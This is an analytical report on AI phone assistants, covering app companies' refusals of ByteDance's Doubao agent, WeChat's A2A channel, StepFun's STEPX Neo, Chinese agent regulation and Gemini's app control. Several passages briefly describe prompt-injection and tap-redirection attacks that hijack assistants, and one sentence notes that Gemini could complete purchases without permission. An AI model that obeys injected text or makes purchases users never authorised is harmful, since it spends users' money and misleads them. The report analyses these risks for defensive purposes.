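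Alibaba's behaviour is the best-known evidence for this view. It refused Doubao access to 23 of its apps, yet its own AI assistant, Qwen, can already place orders in Taobao's instant-delivery service, so Alibaba does not object in principle to an AI that shops for people. 金 describes the policy as admitting Alibaba's own assistant and keeping others out.

The comparison is less conclusive than it looks because Alibaba runs both Qwen and Taobao. It can identify Qwen's orders, limit what Qwen sees and take responsibility when something goes wrong, but it can do none of this with Doubao's simulated taps. A fairer test would be whether Alibaba would let an outside assistant place orders through an interface that gave the company the same control.

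Another Chinese phone nearly provided that test. Two days before ByteDance published its list, the AI company StepFun released an early version of the STEPX Neo, whose assistant uses only the interfaces that apps provide, rather than reading the screen or simulating taps. According to 金, StepFun got nearly a hundred companies to cooperate, including Alipay, Meituan, Didi and parts of Tencent, all of which had refused Doubao.

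This supports the developers' claim that they object to the method, since many accepted an AI assistant once they could control what it did. But Meituan opened only its errand service to StepFun and kept back food delivery. Errands also involve addresses, payments and possible mistakes, so protecting a more valuable business explains the difference better than security does. WeChat did not join, and Tencent is instead developing its own channel for phone assistants.

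StepFun is also a much less threatening partner than ByteDance, which has a shopping service and a huge advertising business. The companies may have been responding to which company was behind the assistant as well as to how it worked. The banks would probably have refused even without any commercial rivalry. For shopping and food delivery companies, keeping customers seems to have mattered at least as much as security.

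DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao as AI assistants, are a clearer case. They have reason to protect the private conversations they hold, but 吕 points to competition. If Doubao could operate their apps, it could get answers from their models while the user dealt only with Doubao.

### ByteDance's own interests

The refusals give ByteDance's apps an advantage on its own phone. Users told 金 that the assistant worked reliably in apps from ByteDance and ZTE, but in only a few others, such as Ctrip and the ride-hailing service Caocao. One owner, Eehan, had it read a travel plan in ByteDance's office app Feishu, search for flights and hotels on Ctrip, and calculate travel times on a map. On JD.com it could compare prices and fill the basket, then hand control back to the user to pay.

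In Qin's example, a user asks the assistant to order a hot latte. The assistant may be unable to do so in an app that has not authorised it, but it can order directly through ByteDance's Douyin and leave the user to confirm the payment. Competitors that refuse Doubao may therefore lose some of the orders they wanted to keep to ByteDance. The assistant would then be steering shoppers to its maker's own store, which Chinese antitrust proposals seek to prevent, even if ByteDance never programmed a preference.

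Phone assistants could also reduce ByteDance's main income, advertising, which depends on people spending time in apps such as Douyin. If an assistant chose videos for people or bought things without their browsing, ByteDance would lose advertising income, as Tencent and Alibaba would. Zhang thinks commissions and service fees from new orders could make up for this, but only if the assistant brings in enough orders.

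## WeChat's own channel for phone assistants

Tencent kept the Doubao assistant out of WeChat but was willing to admit other phone assistants on its own terms. According to 华尔街见闻's *腾讯客服：微信正与华为、小米等多家手机厂商合作推出A2A助手功能*, Tencent's customer service confirmed on 4 June 2026 that WeChat was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and vivo on an agent-to-agent (A2A) arrangement, in which WeChat itself carries out the assistant's instructions.

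Honor's assistant, YOYO, was the first to use the channel. *微信给AI手机留了一道门* (黄, 2026) reports that Honor had been in talks with WeChat since 2025. About half of Honor's active devices already supported the feature when Tencent confirmed it, according to a source quoted in *Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers’ AI Assistants* (Caixin, 2026).

### One message from voice command to delivery

Suppose a user who is busy cooking asks YOYO to tell a friend on WeChat that dinner will be an hour late. The published accounts describe these steps:

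1. The user authorises the connection the first time they use it. Both YOYO and WeChat have to be recent versions, according to 新京报's *发微信不用再点开了？* (2026).
2. YOYO interprets the spoken command. It has to work out that the user wants to send a message, who should get it and what it should say.
3. The phone finds the matching WeChat contact and prepares the text, and the user confirms it. This step appears in 3DM's *微信与手机厂商合作推A2A助手 语音发消息视频通话* (2026).
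4. YOYO sends the instruction to WeChat through an encrypted connection that WeChat controls, according to Cheng, in *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms*.
5. WeChat sends the message in the background and tells YOYO the result.

The user consents to the connection and again to the message. WeChat consents by admitting Honor's assistant and offering it a function for sending messages. Tencent calls this dual authorisation. The friend who receives the message isn't asked for consent, but the friend's own messages stay inside WeChat.

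Honor's assistant still handles the friend's name and the text of the message. If WeChat does the matching in step 3, Honor doesn't need the rest of the contact list. A technology worker told 新京报 that the two programs communicate without going through a server, which gives the user some privacy. That applies only to the link between YOYO and WeChat, so YOYO could still use a server to interpret the command.

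### What the channel could do in its first months

In June, the technology site 爱范儿 tried the channel on an Honor 500 Pro. According to its article *微信终于要给 AI 手机开门了* (2026), YOYO could send text messages, start voice and video calls, and open WeChat's scanner and payment codes. It could not send pictures or stickers, transfer money, send red packets (gifts of money in a chat) or open the pages of official accounts, which businesses and publishers use.

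Opening a payment code comes closest to spending money, because a shop can scan the code to charge the user. But someone has to hold a scanner to the phone, so a remote attacker would find the code hard to exploit.

This was the first time WeChat had agreed to work with the assistants on Chinese Android phones. Apple's Siri can already send WeChat messages, and Samsung's Bixby could do so nine years earlier, before that function disappeared.

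Xiaomi's assistant joined the channel by 1 July, and Oppo had announced its own connection by then. IT之家's *小米超级小爱已支持控制微信* (2026) found that Xiaomi's assistant could send messages and make calls, and that its privacy settings now included a switch for controlling WeChat by voice. Support for pictures, transfers and red packets does not appear to have been added since.

Tencent's representative told users to expect the functions to improve gradually as each partner adapted its phones, but said the core functions would be the same for every maker (Li, 2026, *Tencent Is Working to Let Phone AI Assistants Trigger WeChat Calls, Messages*). 爱范儿 guessed in June that covering the basic everyday functions would take at least half a year.

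### Better security, but less reach

Phone makers had once promised much more. In 2023 and 2024, Honor advertised that YOYO could send WeChat red packets, according to Cheng. An assistant did this through screen automation, opening WeChat, searching for the contact, going through the menu, entering an amount and starting the payment. WeChat blocked such automation. When makers tried to get around the block, a change to WeChat's layout could make the assistant tap the wrong button or select the wrong person.

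An A2A request specifies the action, so moving a button doesn't affect it. The tap-redirection attack that worked on open-source agents wouldn't work here, because there is no tap to redirect. WeChat can also limit or record what the assistant does without logging out the user.

The short list of functions also limits the damage from prompt injection. An attacker who hijacked YOYO through an email might get it to send scam messages to the user's friends, but could not use this channel to read the replies or transfer money.

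The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua warned 新京报 that an error or a malicious instruction could take effect without anything visible on the screen. With screen automation, a user who is watching may see the wrong chat open. The confirmation in step 3 therefore matters, but it protects the user only if it shows the recipient and the full text, and if the assistant can't answer it. The technology worker also said that malware on the phone must not be able to intercept the instructions.

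The channel's main drawback is that the assistant can't read anything in WeChat. It can't find the address a friend sent last week or summarise what a family group decided about Sunday. These would be some of the most useful things a phone assistant could do, but they would also expose the messages of people who never agreed to it, so much of what the assistant loses is a result of the better privacy.

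Other losses have less to do with security. Sending a picture the user has chosen is hardly more dangerous than sending text. The channel also works only on phones whose makers have an agreement with Tencent, and an assistant needs a separate agreement for every other app. 爱范儿 also raises the question of cost, because the phone maker and the app company may both have to run an AI model for one request.

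### StepFun's STEPX Neo

StepFun's STEPX Neo, which went on sale in October 2026 for 3,999 yuan, applies the same principle to a whole phone. Its assistant, Amoo, uses only the interfaces that apps provide. StepFun relies mainly on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a program to offer functions to an AI model. StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, called MCP the best current practice and expects to combine it with A2A, according to 钛媒体's *阶跃发售STEPX Neo*.

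StepFun negotiated with the app companies one at a time, and each could decide how much to offer. Meituan opened its errand service but withheld food delivery, so Amoo has no function for ordering a meal from Meituan, and Meituan didn't need to block anything. An assistant that operates the screen could reach both services in the same app.

智东西 reports that every action on the phone can be audited and undone. Auditing is plausible because each call to an app leaves a record. Undoing every action is harder to promise, since a friend may already have read the message or a café may already have made the coffee.

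The phone still offers food delivery despite Meituan's decision, because StepFun also has a partnership with Alipay. Amoo can pass a request to Alipay's assistant, Abao, which offers more than 300 services on the phone, including takeaways and orders from Taobao's instant-delivery service, according to 爱范儿's *阶跃AI手机STEPX Neo正式发布，接入支付宝阿宝300余项服务* (2026). A user who asks Amoo for dinner may therefore order through one of Meituan's main competitors. An app that refuses to open an interface can lose business to a rival that accepts.

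Alipay lets outside assistants do more than WeChat does. By August 2026 Huawei, vivo and Honor were also testing a connection to Alipay's Abao, according to Internet Info Agency's *Huawei, Vivo, and Honor AI Assistants Integrate Alipay's "Ah Bao"* (2026). Abao handles orders and payments, which WeChat's channel leaves out. This shows that an app company can let an outside assistant start a purchase and still keep control of the transaction. WeChat may have good reason to be more cautious, though, since it has more private conversation to protect than a payment service does.

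### Xiaowei, WeChat's own agent

Tencent was building its own agent while it was opening this narrow channel to phone makers. In late June 2026, some WeChat users noticed two green dots in the corner of the app that opened a chat with Xiaowei, or "Little WeChat", according to Caixin's *China Tech Giants Battle to Build the Ultimate AI Concierge* (2026).

Xiaowei can do much more in WeChat than YOYO can. It organises chats and posts from friends, drafts replies and searches the web, as 何 (2026) reports in *騰訊微信測試 AI 助理 Agent 瞄準 14 億用戶生活應用*. It can also start mini programs, the small apps from other companies that run inside WeChat, to book a flight, call a taxi or order food. WeChat has millions of mini programs, so Xiaowei could become useful for most everyday purchases without the user leaving WeChat.

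In the early version, some transactions took several minutes, and users often had to complete steps by hand. Tencent was aiming for a full public release in the third quarter, according to *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September it was letting a limited group test another feature, in which one user's Xiaowei contacts a friend's (TechNode, *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk*, 2026). A product manager who spoke to 金 doubted that Tencent had enough AI chips to serve all of WeChat's users.

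### Who chooses the shop

A person who tells an assistant "buy me a coffee" leaves it to others to choose the app and then the café. Who makes each choice depends on how the request travels:

| Request | Who picks the app or service | Who picks the seller |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy this on JD.com", by screen automation | The user | The assistant, from JD.com's ranked list |
| "Buy me this", by screen automation | The assistant | The assistant, from the chosen app's ranked list |
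| "Find me a coffee deal", on the STEPX Neo | Amoo | Abao |
| "Order me a coffee", to Xiaowei | The user, by asking inside WeChat | Xiaowei, among the mini programs |
| "Message my friend on WeChat", through A2A | The user | Nobody; there is no sale |

Zhang Yi's argument that sellers would then have little reason to pay for a higher position holds only if the assistant ignores the ranking. Suppose a café pays a delivery app 1 yuan each time someone taps its listing, and one tap in ten leads to an order, so each order costs the café 10 yuan in advertising. If an assistant reads the whole list and compares prices and distances, the top position brings in no extra orders, and the café should stop paying for it.

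If the assistant just takes the first result, the top position becomes more valuable because it decides the sale. The assistant's maker could also sell the assistant's recommendation. The café could pay the maker up to 10 yuan per order and be no worse off than it was with the delivery app. Paid ranking can survive this way, but the money goes to the assistant's maker.

Customers may find the new kind of ranking harder to notice, because a delivery app shows a list in which they can scroll past the advertisements, while an assistant may present a single suggestion. In 爱范儿's example, a user of the STEPX Neo asks for a deal on an iced Americano without sugar, and the two assistants choose an offer, order it and pay without the user opening any app. The announcement says that the system matches offers by location, taste and distance, but does not say whether a café can pay to be ranked first.

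Before any ranking takes place, access can also determine which business gets an order. According to 金, the coffee chain Luckin has opened its ordering interface to Alibaba's assistant, Qwen. This brings Luckin new customers and lets Qwen order coffee. A user who asks Qwen for a coffee without naming a café may well get one from Luckin, even if nobody has paid for the recommendation, because Qwen can't order from a café that has no interface.

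WeChat's A2A channel doesn't yet raise this problem, since a user who sends a message has already named the friend. 爱范儿 thinks Tencent will probably extend the channel to mini programs. The wording of the instruction would then determine which company chooses the café. Honor would choose if YOYO tells WeChat to open Luckin's mini program and order a latte, but WeChat would choose if YOYO only passes on "order me a latte". Tencent controls the channel, so it can decide which of these instructions WeChat accepts.

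### Protecting users or controlling access

Caixin reports that Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, has called assistants that record the user's screen "extremely unsafe and irresponsible". This is a reasonable position for WeChat, which holds private conversations and payment accounts. A2A lets users give voice commands without letting their phone's maker see their friends' messages.

Tencent has also been fairly cautious with its own product. Its president, Martin Lau, said that an agent in WeChat raised privacy and security problems that would take better models to solve, according to 黄, and Tencent released Xiaowei first to a small group of users. It agreed to work with five phone makers whose assistants could compete with Xiaowei, which suggests that keeping rivals out was not its only aim.

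The first objection to Tencent is that it decides which companies can join. Its announcement named the partners but gave no conditions under which others could join. Even StepFun, which lets apps decide what its assistant may do, has not gained access to WeChat. A Tencent insider quoted by Cheng said that a phone agent that can't call WeChat isn't a true system-level agent, and that Tencent would open the channel only when it chose to.

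Phone makers have little power to object because their customers can change phones more easily than they can give up WeChat. The analyst Guo Tianxiang told 金 that Apple and Huawei are in the strongest position because they have their own operating systems, while other makers rely on income from internet companies for preinstalling and distributing apps and providing search. Ma Jihua, who regards A2A as a temporary compromise, expects disputes over whether other companies will accept an arrangement in which WeChat makes the final decisions.

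Xiaowei makes Tencent's position harder to defend. Tencent complained in 2017 that Huawei was using WeChat conversations to recommend restaurants. Xiaowei now organises conversations and orders food. The two cases differ because WeChat already carries those messages and Xiaowei doesn't have to give them to a phone maker. But a friend who wrote a message may not want either company's AI to read it.

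Lau's own standard also applies to WeChat. He told analysts in May that an operating system that offers an agent must get reasonable permissions from the apps, and that otherwise it is taking from them. WeChat hosts mini programs much as Android hosts WeChat. By that standard, a café or taxi company should be able to refuse Xiaowei and still keep its mini program, and Xiaowei should not favour the businesses that pay Tencent the most.

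Security is a good reason for Tencent to keep outside assistants away from chat histories and, at least for now, from transfers, but not for keeping them out of mini programs permanently. Xiaowei can already order food there, and an outside assistant could send WeChat a similar request and leave the payment to the user. The channel was only months old in the autumn of 2026, so access to mini programs may be unfinished. If Xiaowei becomes available to everyone and YOYO still can't order a coffee through WeChat, commercial interest will be the more likely explanation.

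## China's rules for phones with preinstalled agents

China had a voluntary security standard for phone assistants eight months before the first Doubao phone went on sale. In November 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones for use on China's networks, announced that phones with preinstalled AI agents would have to pass extra tests to get a licence. The standard clearly requires the app developer's consent before an assistant operates an app, but the ministry's notice may not require it.

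### The voluntary standard of April 2025

On 3 April 2025, the China Software Industry Association published T/SIA 050-2025, whose title translates as "Security Requirements for Accessibility of Mobile Internet Services". It is a group standard, so companies choose whether to follow it. It covers aids for disabled people and agents that use the accessibility service or other system permissions to carry out tasks in apps. It therefore applies to an assistant with the INJECT_EVENTS permission.

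Nine organisations drafted the standard: three universities, a research institute, a software company, a trade association and three companies from the China Unicom and China Telecom groups. No phone maker took part, and neither did Tencent, Alibaba or ByteDance, so it is hard to dismiss the standard as the work of the companies behind the big apps. But the telecoms groups had their own interests. They sell cloud services, and Sacks describes them as competing with the private internet platforms to shape the rules for agents.

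The main requirements for assistants and operating systems are these:

| Clause | Requirement | Example of what it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 7(a) | Least privilege: the agent requests only the permissions it needs | Asking for the photo library to order a coffee |
| 7(b) | Dual authorisation: the agent acts in an app only after the app and then the user have agreed | The first Doubao phone's operation of WeChat |
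| 7(d) | The privacy policy states why and when the agent uses the accessibility service, and the agent uses it for nothing else | Turning the service on to hail a taxi, then reading chats |
| 7(e) | The user can choose among apps of the same type | Always buying from the maker's own shop |
| 8(a) | The accessibility permission is off until the user explicitly agrees | A preinstalled assistant that has it on by default |
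| 8(b) | A settings page lists every app that has requested the permission, with an easy way to withdraw it | An assistant with no off switch |
| 8(c) | The permission serves only disabled people and others who need special assistance | Using it to book flights for everyone |
| 8(d) | The operating system doesn't use its privileges to take an app's data or call its functions before the app agrees | Capturing an app's screen without its developer's consent |
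| 9(b) | Users learn how the agent handles their data, with an extra explanation if it goes to the cloud | Uploading screenshots without telling the user |

Several phones already on sale would have failed these requirements. The Nanfang institute tested six phones and found that some of their assistants turned on the accessibility permission without notifying the user.

Clauses 7(d) and 8(c) are hard to reconcile. Clause 7(d) lets an agent use the accessibility service for any purpose it has declared, but clause 8(c) reserves the service for people who need assistance. Together they would probably allow an agent to use the service only when helping such people. Google's exemption for accessibility tools depends on an app's main purpose, whereas clause 8(c) depends on whom the agent is helping. The clause 8(c) test would suit someone who finds tapping painful and relies on a general voice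 assistant, but the phone would need a way to identify who needs help, and the standard doesn't provide one.

Clause 7(b) could still create a barrier for people who can't use a touchscreen. Under the standard, a screen reader doesn't need each app's permission, but a voice assistant that carries out tasks does, because it counts as an agent. A shopping app that refused all agents would therefore also exclude customers who rely on such an assistant.

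### Evaluations and a national target

Other bodies issued guidance before the ministry acted. On 1 December 2025, the day the first Doubao phone went on sale, a Chinese committee on cloud computing standards released guidelines for secure interaction by agents, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*.

In April 2026 Xiaomi announced that its miClaw agent was among the first to pass an evaluation of phone assistants by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The result was closer to a certificate of quality than a regulatory approval, since other makers were selling phones with agents that had not passed. TechNode's *Xiaomi miclaw becomes one of the first to pass China's CAICT mobile* (2026) nonetheless calls it a regulatory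 approval.

The government also wanted far more people to use agents. In May 2026 the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning agency jointly issued guidelines that aim for 70% adoption in smart devices by 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026). The guidelines define agents broadly, as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in Sinocism's translation.

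The guidelines came just over two weeks after China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes the timing as a sign that Beijing regards agents as strategically sensitive. A ministry that must both promote and regulate agents has reason to avoid rules that would let large app companies make the phones useless.

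### The November 2026 notice

The ministry's notice, published on 6 November, applies to phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices that come with an agent installed. It builds on an existing system in which licensed devices carry a mark. According to the mark's official specification, six characters of its 21-character code identify the model.

National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) and Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) describe the new requirements, which follow a device from testing to later updates:

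1. Before sale, the maker has the agent tested for compatibility with the device. The device also undergoes an assessment of fraud risk and a test of its defences against fraud.
2. The agent should have its own unique identity code, based on national standards for connecting agents.
3. The phones that customers buy must match the one that passed. If the maker makes a major change, it has to report this to the ministry and have the device tested as required.
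4. Before updating an agent on phones already in use, the maker draws up a plan, has experts assess it and seeks comments. Only then can it offer the update to users.
5. App stores should offer users only agents that are compatible with their model of phone.

Shanghai Securities News's *智能体终端准入新规落地* (2026) reports that makers must submit the update plan to the ministry in advance and specify the timing, the number and type of users, and the safeguards. Some makers had previously released new functions before filing the paperwork.

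The control over updates may matter more than the test before sale, because a maker can give an assistant new abilities after the phone is sold. Honor, for example, planned to switch on YOYO's screen automation on phones it was already selling. An assistant can also change when its maker replaces the AI model on a server, without sending anything to the phone. Xinhua refers to updates sent online "and by other means", which may or may not include changes made on a server.

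The identity code could help with the banks' complaint that they can't tell an assistant from a customer, but only if the phone passed the code to the bank's app with every tap. Shanghai Securities News writes that the code will make agents' behaviour traceable, but none of the three reports mentions sending it to apps. If only the ministry and the phone maker can see the code, it would help them investigate fraud but wouldn't help the bank stop it.

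The fraud tests also leave a gap, because a phone might warn its owner about a suspicious payee and still let a malicious product listing hijack the assistant. Xinhua says the notice covers network security, data security and the use of permissions, among other areas, but neither Xinhua nor National Business Daily mentions a test for this kind of attack, known as prompt injection.

### Whether developers have to agree

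Reports differ on how much control the notice gives developers over agents' access to their apps, the issue that matters most to app companies. According to Xinhua, the ministry will "promote" declarations by developers on whether they agree to let agents call their apps. Shanghai Securities News describes a much stricter rule, under which agents may not call an app unless its developer has authorised them with an electronic signature.

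The difference matters for ByteDance's SAEP, which treats a developer's silence as agreement. ByteDance can probably keep operating apps whose developers haven't replied if the ministry is only encouraging declarations, but it would have to stop if the stricter version is right. Xinhua's wording is safer to rely on because it reads like a summary of an official text, while the newspaper mixes the requirements with praise for them. Even so, the ministry clearly expects app developers to have a say.

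### What binds, and from when

According to National Business Daily's summary, makers must have their phones tested, sell phones that match the tested ones, and report major changes. It is less clear that the identity code is required, because makers need only use the national standards as a reference. The April 2025 standard is voluntary unless the ministry includes its clauses in the licensing tests, and none of the reports states that it has.

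None of the three reports gives a start date or a penalty. A phone that fails would presumably not get a licence, which is a serious sanction for a maker with a planned launch date. Shanghai Securities News also reports that app stores must get unsafe or incompatible agents fixed by a deadline or remove them.

The ministry seems to have begun licensing such phones before it published the notice, since Honor had announced one of the first approvals for an "AI agent phone" about a month earlier. The notice's effect on phones already on sale, such as ByteDance and ZTE's NaviX Ultra, is less clear, but their makers would probably need a review before the assistant's next major update.

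Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Shanghai Securities News that the new rules had ended a period in which makers put functions ahead of compliance. Xiang considers reliability the hardest remaining problem, because an assistant must handle vague requests and countless different app screens. A test before sale can cover only some of them. Xiang also wants independent security audits to be required for a licence. These would be especially useful for checking what happens on a company's servers.

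### Consent under data protection law

China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to tell people what it collects about them and get their consent. Reed Smith, an international law firm, points out that an agent working from screenshots also captures information that never appears in its answer. For example, an assistant looking through a chat for a restaurant's address might also capture a friend's remarks about an illness. The firm calls this "silent collection" and advises companies to include it when they check their compliance.

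The law firm Reed Smith is writing for businesses whose staff use agents, but agents on phones raise the same privacy problem. If the phone maker sends a screenshot to another company's model, Chinese law requires an agreement between the companies on how to handle the data and an assessment of the effect on people's privacy.

Wang Yuan, whom Sacks cites, proposes "dynamic" consent, which users can adjust as an agent's use of their data changes. Wang accepts that this could produce too many pop-ups, and also suggests deleting data automatically after a fixed time and removing personal details more effectively.

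Other Chinese proposals would require phones to process the most sensitive material, such as chats and photo albums, without sending it to the cloud. This would protect other people in a chat better than another pop-up, which they never see. But it would greatly limit what assistants can do, because Chinese phone makers still rely on the cloud for complicated tasks. Without the cloud, an assistant might be able to find a restaurant's address in a chat but not use the whole conversation to plan an evening. Xiang's compromise is to favor processing on the phone and delete any data sent to the cloud immediately after use. That reduces the risk of a later leak, but the company still receives the data.

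The law also doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a costly mistake. Reed Smith writes that under existing rules on agency and product liability, it is unclear whether responsibility falls on the agent's developer, the model's supplier, the company that deployed the agent or the user. It recommends that businesses divide the risk by contract, but people who buy a phone can't negotiate such a contract.

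### Compulsory return of control at payment

Chen Tianhao recommends a standard, possibly compulsory, under which an assistant must recognise a high-risk action, pause and hand control back to the user. ByteDance and Google already have the user complete or confirm payments, so a compulsory standard would mainly oblige them to keep doing so. It would matter more for a company tempted to drop the interruption because customers found it annoying.

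The rule would need to define payment carefully, because with password-free payment, the tap that places an order may also pay for it. An assistant that waited for a payment screen would then stop too late. Regulators could instead require the handover before any action that commits the user's money, including placing an order with automatic payment. The payment app could mark these actions so that the assistant can identify them reliably.

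The case for requiring agents to hand control back to the user is stronger for payments and transfers than for messages, where a clear confirmation of the recipient and content may be enough.

A Chinese financial technology alliance has already published recommendations on agents in financial apps, including preliminary data guidelines and examples of how institutions use agents. Xinhua says the November notice covers how agents carry out tasks, but doesn't mention a compulsory handover.

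### Favouring one's own shop and blocking a rival

Chinese antitrust proposals would ban assistants from steering buyers to their makers' own shops, and clause 7(e) of the April 2025 standard addresses the same problem by letting users choose among similar apps. But users can choose only among apps that the assistant can operate. If Taobao refuses to let Doubao operate its app, ByteDance could let users choose freely among the remaining apps and still send most orders to its own app, Douyin.

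Banning assistants from steering users to their maker's own shop would not solve this by itself either. While Taobao kept refusing the assistant, an assistant that could not suggest Douyin would have to hand the task back to the user or find a smaller shop. The ban would protect Taobao from a competitor without giving the customer more choice. It would therefore work better with some limit on refusals by large apps.

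Sacks writes that the Anti-Monopoly Law already prohibits some ways of acquiring data, which Chinese experts call traffic hijacking. App companies could use this argument against an assistant that reads their pages without permission. But competition law usually puts the heaviest duties on dominant companies. WeChat is almost indispensable in China, while the Doubao phone has sold in small numbers. On market power alone, the case for examining WeChat's refusals is stronger than the case for examining Doubao's recommendations. That could change if ByteDance's assistant spread to phones from many manufacturers.

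### Whom an app's right to refuse protects

Clause 7(b) of the standard bars an agent from acting until the app has authorised it, and the app doesn't have to justify withholding authorisation. Clause 9(a) also lets an app refuse "unreasonable" operations in order to protect users, which seems to require a reason connected with those users. An app company could avoid this limit by never authorising the agent.

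Banks have little commercial reason to keep assistants out, so the broad right to refuse access mostly protects their customers. WeChat's refusal also protects the user's friends, who haven't agreed to let an assistant read their messages.

The user-protection argument is much weaker when a shopping app blocks an assistant from comparing prices. Prices are not private, and comparing them benefits customers, though the seller and the platform may lose from it. If the company behind the app is concerned about exposing addresses and past orders, it could offer the assistant a separate search function.

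A rule could separate the two motives by requiring the owner of a large app to apply the same conditions to its own assistant and to outside ones. Alibaba could then require Doubao to identify itself, leave payment to the user and not access order histories, but it could not refuse Doubao access once Doubao met the conditions that Qwen meets. Neither the standard nor the notice, as reported, includes such a requirement. Without it, incumbents decide how far the right to refuse protects users and how far it protects their own business.

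Requiring agents to have a signed authorisation would also favour large companies. Tencent and Taobao could keep an assistant out by doing nothing, while a small restaurant chain that wants the extra orders would have to learn about the system and sign up. StepFun's assistant works only with companies that have signed up, whereas ByteDance's approach in principle let its assistant operate every non-financial app whose developer had not refused. Requiring a signature would protect developers who had never heard of the assistant, but it could leave users with an assistant that works mainly with companies big enough to negotiate. A simple declaration covering every certified assistant at once would reduce that problem, and the ministry could provide the form.

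## Gemini's control of apps on Android phones

Outside China, Google's Gemini now does much of what ByteDance promised with the Doubao phone, but Google began with six apps rather than nearly every app. It announced the service on 25 February 2026 for Samsung's Galaxy S26 and its own Pixel 10. Gemini can call an app's App Functions if the app offers them. Otherwise, it can use Computer Control, which operates the app in a separate virtual window, but only if the app is on a list that Google keeps.

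### Apps that cooperate

Google first showcased App Functions with Samsung's photo app, Gallery. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) explains that a Galaxy S26 owner can ask Gemini for pictures of a cat. Gemini picks the right function, Gallery finds the photos, and they appear in the Gemini app, where the owner can send them to a friend. Gemini could already handle calendars, notes and to-do lists this way on several manufacturers' phones.

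By May, App Functions supported tasks in 25 apps, according to *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (McCullough, 2026). Google was also running a private test with the Korean messaging service KakaoTalk, using functions that send a message or start a voice call. Neither function requires Gemini to read anyone's chats, so the arrangement resembles WeChat's channel for Chinese phone makers.

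Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" with App Functions. Developers do control the functions, but offering none doesn't stop Gemini from operating the app, because Computer Control works without them.

### From six apps to 134

Computer Control started in the United States and Korea with food delivery, grocery and ride apps. Samsung put the Galaxy S26 on sale on 11 March, and Google began the rollout that month with Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. The Pixel 10 got the feature later, though not in Korea. In July Google said it was expanding the feature to more than 40 apps.

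The list of apps that support Gemini task automation had grown to 134 by November, including 20 still in testing, according to Siddiqui (2026, *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*). The service was still in beta but had reached the UK, India and Japan on the Pixel 10, Pixel 11 and Galaxy S26, according to Rijo (2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). Google markets app control as part of Gemini Intelligence, a wider set of features that it extended to more phones that month, including the Motorola Signature 27 (Thirumalai, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence*).

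Gemini can operate a listed app only if the app's signing certificate matches the one on the Play Store. This should keep out the kind of fake app that fooled the commercial agents in the study by Wu and colleagues. Some listed apps, such as Microsoft Word and Outlook, don't yet work with Gemini's automation.

The list also affects competition between apps. In India, Gemini can operate Zomato and Blinkit, which belong to the same company, but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. That may only reflect the order in which Google tests apps. But until Google adds Swiggy, a user who wants Gemini to order dinner through an app has a reason to choose Zomato.

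Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes more ambitious tasks than reordering a coffee. In one example, Gemini finds a class syllabus in Gmail and puts the books in a shopping basket. In another, the user photographs a travel brochure and asks for a similar tour on Expedia. These tasks would save more effort, but someone other than the user wrote the syllabus and the brochure, and either could contain a prompt injection, as the calendar invitations did in the published attack on Gemini.

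### What the user confirms and what Google blocks

After the user approves the first use, a setting offers three choices: always allow, ask every time, or do not allow. During a task, the user can watch the virtual window, stop the task, or take over.

Google designed Gemini to treat sensitive steps in two ways:

- For passwords, payment details, sign-ins, new accounts and the final step of a transaction, Gemini may pause and have the user take control.
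- For messages, such as one to a driver, and for changes to details such as the delivery address, it aims to ask for confirmation and then do the step itself.

*Everyday Moments, Made Easier with Galaxy AI* (2026), published by Samsung, gives the example of booking a taxi on the Galaxy S26. The user holds the side button and asks for a ride, and Gemini opens the taxi app and prepares the booking for the user to approve.

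Google restricts the service to adults with personal accounts and tells them not to use it for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information. By default, Android 17 blocks automation in work profiles, which keep an employer's apps separate from the phone owner's, but employers can allow it. Employers can also switch it off on phones they fully manage, according to Bayton, a guide to Android for businesses.

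The phrases "may pause" and "aims to ask" do not guarantee that Gemini will stop or ask. Google warns that Gemini could complete a purchase without permission, and its help page makes the user responsible for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". Google also calls monitoring the most important protection. That advice is hard to reconcile with Gemini's main attraction, which is that it works in the background while the user does something else.

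Google makes a running task hard to overlook by showing a notification that the user can't dismiss. It also said that Android's Privacy Dashboard would soon show which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. This would help a user investigate an order they don't recognise, but not if they first notice the charge on a card statement a week later.

The virtual window runs on the phone, but according to 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits*, processing on Google's servers determines where to scroll, tap and type. Google therefore receives what the app displays during the task, which could include a home address or past orders. At launch, free users could make five requests a day, and subscribers to the most expensive plan could make 120.

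### Whether an app can opt out

Before an assistant operates an app, Android checks that the app is on a list of permitted apps and not on a list of forbidden ones, according to Google's *VirtualDeviceManager*, a reference page for programmers. Phone makers can remove apps from the first list or add apps to the second, but they can't permit an app that Google has left off the first.

Android could therefore easily enforce a developer's refusal by putting the app on the forbidden list. But Google's developer documentation doesn't describe a way to request this or explain how an app gets onto the permitted list. McCullough calls the first food and ride companies "partners", which suggests that they agreed to take part. It is less clear that the developers of all 134 apps on the permitted list did.

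Unlike Google's rule, ByteDance's SAEP treats a developer's silence as agreement by default. Google's rule is safer for a small developer who has never heard of either assistant. ByteDance's is better for a developer who wants to refuse, because it provides a form and a public list of refusals. Google could offer both advantages by publishing its list and letting developers remove themselves from it.

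### The Galaxy S26 compared with the Doubao phone

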